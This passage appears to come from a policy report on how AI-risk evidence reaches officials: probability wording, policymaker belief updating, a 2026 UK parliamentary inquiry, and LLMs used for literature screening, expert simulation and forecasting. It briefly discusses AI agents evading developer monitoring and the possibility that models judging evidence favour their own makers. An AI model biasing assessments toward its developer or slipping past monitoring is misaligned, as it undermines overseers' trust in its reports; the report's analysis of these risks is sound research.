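| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
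| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC one. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" can correctly describe a 95% chance. An official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which definitions each one uses.

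Neither scale suits rare catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The American scale has no term for the first estimate, and the second falls under "almost no chance". A safeguard certain to prevent a harm 1,000 times its cost is worth adopting if the harm is more than 0.1% likely. Both estimates exceed that threshold, but most readers would dismiss a risk described as "almost no chance".

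Expressing ordinary probabilities in words also loses information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal scales, including the one American analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

### How readers interpret the words

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) is the largest test of the IPCC's scale, with more than 10,000 participants across 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities they conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated "very likely" outcomes and overestimated "very unlikely" ones. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their estimates closer to the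 official meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar in all the samples.

Readers interpret probability phrases much more accurately when the numerical range is printed beside each phrase. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, randomly gave 924 people one of four versions of a text that used the American scale. Only 32% of interpretations matched the official ranges when the text had no guide, compared with 66% when the range followed each phrase in brackets. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made no substantial difference. Many assessments print their scale once, in an introduction or a footnote, which is closer to the versions that didn't help much.

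A third of the interpretations were wrong even when the sentence included the number. One reason may be readers' existing views. In an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, Americans' interpretations of IPCC phrases varied with their politics and their views on climate change.

Most of these participants were not officials. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested national security professionals and found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. Analysts have long worried about the opposite effect, that numbers would make decision-makers reckless by giving guesses a false precision. The worry was partly right about the people producing the estimates. When participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made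 them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose the level based on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. Under the IPCC's guidance, a likelihood term with no confidence level attached implies high or very high confidence, so readers need to know this rule to interpret the term correctly.

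Confidence and likelihood measure different things, but readers merge them, and so do the people who write the reports. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed IPCC authors, who gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". Weaker evidence usually does justify a wider range, but IPCC guidance fixes the range for each term whatever the confidence level. American agencies avoid the problem by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but this makes it easier to quote one without the other.

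It may be better to replace the word "confidence" with what it is supposed to convey. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser split it into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Each part affected national security professionals' decisions differently. The third is probably the most useful for AI. An official may want to wait for a test due in two months if it could move a 30% estimate to 5% or 80%, but would gain nothing by waiting if no foreseeable research would change the estimate.

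### How officials update their beliefs

Officials who understand a finding may still give it the wrong weight. *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw new results and revised their estimates. Policymakers responded more to good news than to bad news. They also took too little account of how uncertain the new results were ("variance neglect").

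Suppose an official expects a training scheme to raise a test score by 4 points, with a standard error of 2, and a new study finds a gain of 10 points. If the study's standard error is also 2, the official should give the study and the earlier estimate equal weight and now expect 7 points. If the study's standard error is 6, the official should give it a tenth of the weight and expect 4.6 points. An official who ignores the study's standard error would arrive at the same estimate in both cases.

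Variance neglect is a particular danger in AI, where a small trial and a large one can produce equally striking headlines. How the preference for good news applies to AI is less clear. The experiments concerned programmes that officials hoped would work. The closest parallel is evidence on whether a safeguard works, and officials may be too quick to believe that it does.

Giving policymakers more evidence does not reliably correct their bias. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians data on the performance of public and private services. The politicians interpreted the figures in line with their existing attitudes, and more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. Longer assessments with more citations may therefore do little to persuade a sceptical minister.

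Changing the presentation works better. Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, found that US federal policymakers' valuations of programmes barely depended on how much the programmes achieved, such as how many people they reached. Their valuations depended more on impact when they saw two programmes side by side or were given the cost per person affected. An AI risk assessment could do both by comparing a safeguard with an alternative in the same table and giving the cost per unit of risk removed. Calculating that cost requires a risk estimate, though, which the two international AI assessments seldom give.

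Clearer summaries improve comprehension. *Summary-of-findings tables in Cochrane reviews* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports two small trials of a table that lists the effect and GRADE rating for each outcome in a medical review. In the second trial, with 33 participants, 93% of those who had the table answered a question about the results correctly, against 44% of those who didn't. People with the table found key information in an average of 90 seconds, compared with four minutes for the others. But Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016) systematically reviewed six studies of such summaries for health policymakers and managers, and concluded that it was unclear whether the summaries led anyone to use the evidence more.

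### From belief to policy

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests they attend to some aspects of quality, but they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

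In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose municipalities whose mayors would learn about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers reliably increase payments. This information made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The result is impressive because the researchers measured what governments did, not what officials said they would do. But it is close to a best case, because the letters were cheap, had strong evidence behind them and faced no organised opposition. A rule that delays the release of an AI model would have none of these advantages.

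Even governments that produce the evidence often fail to use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials run by 30 US cities. The cities had tested changes to letters and other messages to residents, and they adopted the tested version in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. The best predictor was whether the city was already sending the message before the trial, because staff then only had to change its text.

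An assessment body can take advantage of this inertia. Governments are more likely to act on a finding that identifies an outdated line in a cybersecurity agency's guidance than on an equally strong finding that requires a new office. For AI, this favours advice that fits into the procurement rules, security standards and incident reporting systems that governments already run.

### How much evidence should a government require?

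Researchers who want evidence-based AI policy disagree about what to do before the evidence arrives, which is the evidence dilemma in practice. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions, partly because it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He then asked a group of academics for advice.

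Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued that the relevant evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical experience as well as harms that have already occurred. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

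Several members of that group then set out a general position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. They argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more transparency about safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe AI systems. They also want credible scientific bodies to build consensus where experts disagree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference take on that role.

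Casper and colleagues are more suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based", which they argue helped protect industry in the tobacco and fossil fuel debates. They list 15 regulatory goals that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all have substantial room to do more.

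The two camps therefore agree on most of what governments should do first, but differ on what an absence of evidence means. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to reflect scientific understanding rather than hype, which puts the burden of proof on those who warn of dangers nobody has observed. Casper and colleagues answer that companies hold much of the evidence, so putting the burden there rewards companies for not looking for dangers. This is a strong point, and it also applies to weak disclosure laws, because a developer that must publish the tests it runs, but need not run any, has a reason to run fewer.

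The historical argument is incomplete because the warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels proved right, and a fair test would also count false alarms. The European Environment Agency attempted this in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which examined 88 cases where regulators had allegedly acted against risks that turned out not to exist. It accepted only four as false alarms. That supports Casper and colleagues, although the agency favours precaution, and the science on some of the 88 risks was still unsettled.

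A more basic objection is to using probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have neither a comparable set of past events nor a tested theory from which to derive such numbers, so the estimates are feelings expressed as numbers. Surveys that give 5% for one wording and 10% for a narrower one support their argument. It is a good reason not to base a policy on any single figure. It is less persuasive against publishing a range, since an official who decides without a number still assumes that the risk is above or below some threshold, and nobody can check that assumption.

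### A committee turns evidence into recommendations

The British Parliament offers a recent example of the whole process. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of 11 MPs from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The committee had held its main hearing on AI safety only five weeks earlier.

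The committee published some of its questions in advance, as systematic reviewers do. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it said it could ask whether safety testing before release should be mandatory and whether companies would accept compulsory incident reporting. Both subjects reappear among the ten gaps. Unlike reviewers writing a protocol, though, the committee focused on particular remedies from the start and did not commit to a rule for weighing the answers.

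Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first at the hearing on 13 October. Daniel Kokotajlo told the MPs that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Steven Adler described resistance within OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", but acknowledged that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from the government's AI Security Institute and senior officials.

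Letting opposing witnesses answer each other checks their claims, much as Morgan does by taking along a colleague to challenge experts. It also brought out information that no literature search would have found. But people who resign over safety are a self-selected group, and a hearing cannot show how many of their former colleagues disagree.

The claims in the opening chapter of *Guardrails for growth* rest on several kinds of evidence.

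| Claim | Evidence cited | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth | OECD estimates | Economic modelling |
| Frontier AI is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks | Answers to the committee's questions | Oral testimony |
| Rogue actors are interested in AI for attacks and biological weapons | Annual update by the head of MI5, the domestic security service | Official statement |
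| The UK could lead in exporting AI assurance (testing and checking services) | Answers at an April 2026 hearing on AI and the workforce | Oral testimony |

None of these is a systematic review or an elicited probability. The committee also treated benefits and risks differently. It converted the top of the OECD's estimated range into up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom would give about £12 billion and £120 billion. The summary gives no figure for the harms, so a minister cannot weigh them against the benefits.

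That matters less for some recommendations than for others. Five of the ten gaps concern information the government lacks: access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. An official can support filling these gaps without knowing how likely a disaster is, as Casper and colleagues argue. Powers to halt a deployment are different because somebody must decide when to use them. The committee recognised this by listing the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds as the first gap. It said the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable.

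The MPs also had a neutral synthesis available. The House of Commons Library, which briefs members of all parties, had published Rough's *AI safety* (2026) the day before the hearing. The briefing describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee's summary includes little of that disagreement and states as a fact that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks".

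The government's own experts were more cautious. On 29 November, the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them without a change of course (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read passages from the letter to senior MPs on 30 November, and Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

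Readers can't tell from the wording whether the committee and the institute disagree about the danger or differ only in style, because "could" can describe a probability of 5% or 80%.

Burnham answered with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says all nations should rally behind human control. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed its report. Both include independent verification and rapid incident reporting. But Burnham attributed the intervention to the institute, conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so the overlap does not show that the report caused it. The principles are not yet law.

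Burnham supported the case by saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase may well be alarming, but Burnham gave no totals in that answer. Six reports in November after five in the previous six months would fit the description as well as 600 after 500. Victims may also have become better at recognising AI's involvement, or more willing to report it.

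### What an actionable judgment contains

The passages Burnham read out contain a claim and a rough level of confidence. An official choosing between particular measures also needs a probability, a statement of what would change it, and the decision it bears on. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2027, outside testers will find that at least one leading developer's monitoring misses more than a tenth of staged rule-breaking by its own AI agents |
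| Probability | 40%; individual panel members range from 15% to 70% |
| Confidence | Low, because the only two earlier tests both examined the same company |
| What would change it | Below 20% if three more companies pass such a test; above 60% if another serious incident goes unnoticed for a week |
| Decision | Whether to require outside audits of monitoring before a developer uses a new model internally |

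Each row corrects one of the failures described above. The claim has a date and a test, so it can be shown to be wrong. The number appears beside the words, where Wintle and colleagues found that readers use it, and the panel's range shows disagreement that an average would hide. The confidence row gives a reason, and the official can see from the next row whether waiting is worthwhile.

The last row determines how precise the others need to be. Suppose ministers decide that audits are worthwhile if the claim is more than 10% likely, but that a ban on internal use of new models is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 50% likely. Every panel member's estimate is above 10%, so ministers can require audits without settling who is right. The estimates fall on both sides of 50%, so the case for a ban depends on which panel members the ministers believe, and testing three more companies could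 help them more than another round of expert discussion.

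## Can AI systems do the condensing?

Somebody has to read the research before an official can get a dated, numerical judgment based on it. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, cite an estimate that a person takes about 89 seconds to screen one paper. At that pace, one person would need more than 11 weeks of full-time work to screen the 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Two older language models screened about 110 records a minute in a medical test, a rate that would finish the job in under three hours. That speed is useful only if the models find the right studies and report them correctly.

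### Screening and data extraction

Researchers judge a screener by its sensitivity (or recall), the share of relevant studies it keeps, and its specificity, the share of irrelevant studies it rejects. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2026) reports the strongest results, from a system called otto-SR. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for human researchers. At these rates, in a search that returns 2,000 records, 50 of them relevant, otto-SR would miss about two relevant studies and the humans about nine. Both would let through about 40 irrelevant ones.

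The humans may have been a weak comparison. They missed 18% of the relevant studies, while pairs of volunteers in the randomised trial of double screening missed only 3%, though on different reviews. But Cao's team also used otto-SR to redo 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that Cao estimates would take people about 12 work-years. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. According to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, two people then checked the output. The extra studies made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one.

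Language models do less well when the inclusion rules are harder to apply. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. Two runs of GPT-5.4 and two human workflows each found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that proved eligible. Gemini 3.1 found 84%, but it kept 57% of all records for full reading, compared with 42% to 45% for the others. The true shares found are probably somewhat lower, because nobody read the full text of records that every workflow contributing to the review had rejected.

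Newer models still do not screen studies reliably. Huotala and colleagues tested eight recent models and seven older ones on software engineering reviews. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect screening, the recent models averaged 0.365 and the older ones 0.347, and scores varied more between reviews than between models. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026), two models kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, while in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), two others kept 67.5% and 80%.

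A review of AI risk would probably resemble the harder cases because the field's vocabulary is inconsistent. A team that wants to use a model should first have people screen a few hundred of the team's own records and measure what the model misses, since a model that did well on someone else's medical review may not do as well on AI risk research.

In data extraction, the step after screening, otto-SR extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (2025), found that two commercial tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2%. The tools made up seven entries, about 4% of the total. Invented entries are a particular danger in reviews of AI research because fewer than a fifth of papers give the date of their tests, and a model that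 fills in a plausible date hides the omission from the reviewer.

Helms Andersen and colleagues propose replacing the second human extractor with an AI tool and having that person compare the human and AI versions instead. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (2026) describes two health agencies that are more cautious. Germany's IQWiG and England's NICE, which assess medical treatments, accept machine learning as an aid to screening but have made no formal recommendations on AI-assisted extraction.

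### Summarizing

A summary can report every number correctly and still overstate how widely the findings apply. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models turned limited findings into broader claims, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

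The evidence on later models is indirect. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did. These conclusions included generics, which are sentences such as "chatbots persuade voters" that don't specify which chatbots or which voters. The paper urges caution in using ChatGPT-5 to summarize science. The newest models may do better, since ChatGPT-5 is more than a year old and rating a sentence is a different task from writing one.

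Summarizers that broaden claims are a bigger problem when they summarize AI research, because about half of the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor checked already drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. An assessment body could reduce the risk by requiring every summary sentence to name the system, the date and the kind of participant.

Models make other errors when they write for officials. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs. Some put recommendations in the section meant to describe the problem, and others reduced complex findings to vague summaries. When asked to verify claims, leading models accepted too many that only sounded plausible. The two international AI assessments avoid recommendations, so their editors would have to check a model's descriptions for them.

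### Simulated expert panels

Convening experts takes far longer than screening abstracts, so replacing the experts with AI would save more time. Lorenz and Fritz tried this with Scalable Delphi, in which people specify the problem and language models then fill every role in the Delphi study. The five simulated experts each have a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

Nobody knows the true probability of most of the events such panels estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could look up. On three hacking benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's score and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the other agents' average score as the prediction would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.91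 to 0.98.

This test used only one round, so it shows that the averaged estimates were good but not that the Delphi discussion improved them. Like seed questions about test scores, it also does not test skill at predicting damage.

The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated.

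They then compared the simulated panels with three groups of human experts. In a study of how much AI helps attackers write malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from the same human panel's by 12.8 points. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models followed the human estimates less closely. Their estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Agreement with human panels is only weak support, because nobody has been able to score those panels either.

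The third comparison repeated SaferAI's ransomware study. Both simulated panels initially put the ransom below its level in a world without AI. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel had mistakenly started from the product of the two, $165,000, instead of the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and reran it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Rerunning it with human experts would have meant reconvening the panel. Reruns can also include new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations published after the original study, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

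The same mistake also shows how little five personas add. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 points per task before discussion, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. When an official sees five simulated experts agree, the agreement therefore comes mostly from the model they share. A panel of several companies' models would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

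### Forecasting

Forecasting allows a cleaner test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. By July 2026, systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms.

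Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the best ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

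The two results are compatible, because both are statistical ties. But the benchmarks differ in ways that could put either side ahead:

- **Human opponents:** ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Metaculus uses new predictions from its professionals each season and combines them into a team.
- **Questions:** *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, half of them generated automatically from data such as share prices. Metaculus's staff write their questions by hand and include numerical and multiple-choice ones.
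- **Available information:** some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, which a system can simply copy.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues the first and last of these points. It says the 2024 superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals. It also notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

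Neither benchmark covers the forecasts that officials need most, which are conditional ones, such as what will happen if the government requires audits and what will happen if it does not. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

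AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. This error fits the earlier pattern, so an assessment body should correct an AI forecaster's near-term capability forecasts as it would an expert panel's.

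### What an AI-written assessment would lack

Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) that even an accurate AI summary would not do the IPCC's job. The IPCC's sixth assessment took more than 700 authors and ran to about 8,000 pages. They think its value lies partly in the discussions through which those scientists reach a shared understanding, and in the approval sessions where governments agree on the summary. They write that AI could excel at synthesizing the literature "whilst fundamentally undermining" that agreement.

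They illustrate the danger with scenarios, which they stress are not predictions. In one, people come to trust AI output more than human judgment. Groups with a political agenda then use AI to publish "shadow versions" of the IPCC's report based on the same studies, and readers pick the version they like. Governments that rely on American systems may also get different answers from those that rely on Chinese ones. This is an argument about institutions, and nobody has measured whether people would respect an AI-written assessment less.

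The case for AI assistance is also strong. Models can search in many languages, which would help researchers whose work appears outside English-language journals. They can log every study they reject and why, which would address the complaint that IPCC readers cannot tell rejected studies from missed ones. They can also repeat a search every week. For AI risk, though, faster reviewing removes only part of the delay, because the studies themselves come out late.

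Buck and colleagues raise the possibility of each chapter team producing an AI version of its chapter and explaining where its own judgment differs from the AI's. They worry that this would exhaust and demoralise authors. It seems worthwhile on a small scale, because a list of studies that only the model included would help authors find omissions before critics do.

Their argument about governments applies less to AI than to climate, since no government approves either of the international AI assessments. Their argument about scientists applies fully. When the UN panel publishes a finding, officials can ask 40 named people to defend it. Those members would find it harder to defend a finding that a model had drafted and they had only checked.

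### Models judging their own makers

Using AI models to screen studies or rate evidence would create a conflict of interest in AI risk assessments that climate assessments do not have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and assessors judge the safety of those companies' products. A company's model would therefore influence how much weight assessors give to evidence against that company.

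*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns of a related bias, that models used as judges may prefer their own output. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) notes that several extraction studies let models grade themselves. But evidence that models prefer their own text does not establish that they favour their makers. The results of Scalable Delphi give no hint that companies' models play down AI risk, since Opus 4.1 estimated a higher risk of AI-assisted malware than the human experts did. However, that question was about AI in general, and no particular company stood to lose from the answer.

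Researchers could easily test whether a developer's name affects a model's certainty rating by giving the model the same safety report several times and changing only the name. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) uses a similar design, showing each pair of summaries in both orders to test whether the order affects the judge's preference.

Hiding the developer's name is the obvious remedy, but it can make predictions much less accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and real scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Most of the panel's accuracy came from knowing which system it was judging. Assessors could hide names when a model extracts data or checks for risk of bias, where the developer's identity matters less, but not when it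 estimates how capable a system is.

Researchers have tested several other safeguards, mostly against random errors.

| Safeguard | Result | Would it reduce bias towards a maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a study if either of two runs of the same model keeps it | Recall rises from about 83% to 87%, with about 47 more papers to read (calculated from Figalová and colleagues) | No |
| Use two language models as a pair of screeners | Average recall of 99%, but 73% of the papers kept were irrelevant (a 2025 test cited by Huotala and colleagues) | Only if different companies made them |
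| Refine unclear inclusion rules | Slightly higher recall (Huotala and colleagues) | No |
| Average the relevance scores of several models | Reliable ranking of records; adding a debate between models brought no consistent gain (a 2026 test cited by Figalová and colleagues) | Only if different companies made them |
| Adjust a bot's probabilities using its past record | Brier score improves by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (*AI forecasting in 2026*) | No |

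The first row is based on a test in which Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions. The runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. A reviewer who runs a model once can't know which relevant studies a second run would have found.

Using models from different companies is the most promising safeguard against the conflict of interest. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026) explores relying on models' decisions when all of them agree. If rival companies made the models, a bias towards one maker would tend to show up as disagreement, which a person could examine. But a bias in favour of the whole industry might not show up, because all the models could share it.

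Assessors could also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, so that developers could not change the model during a review or see what the assessors asked it. Two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted hacking scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did. But open-weight models also come from companies that an assessment covers, so people would still have to rate the certainty of any evidence that a developer supplied about itself.
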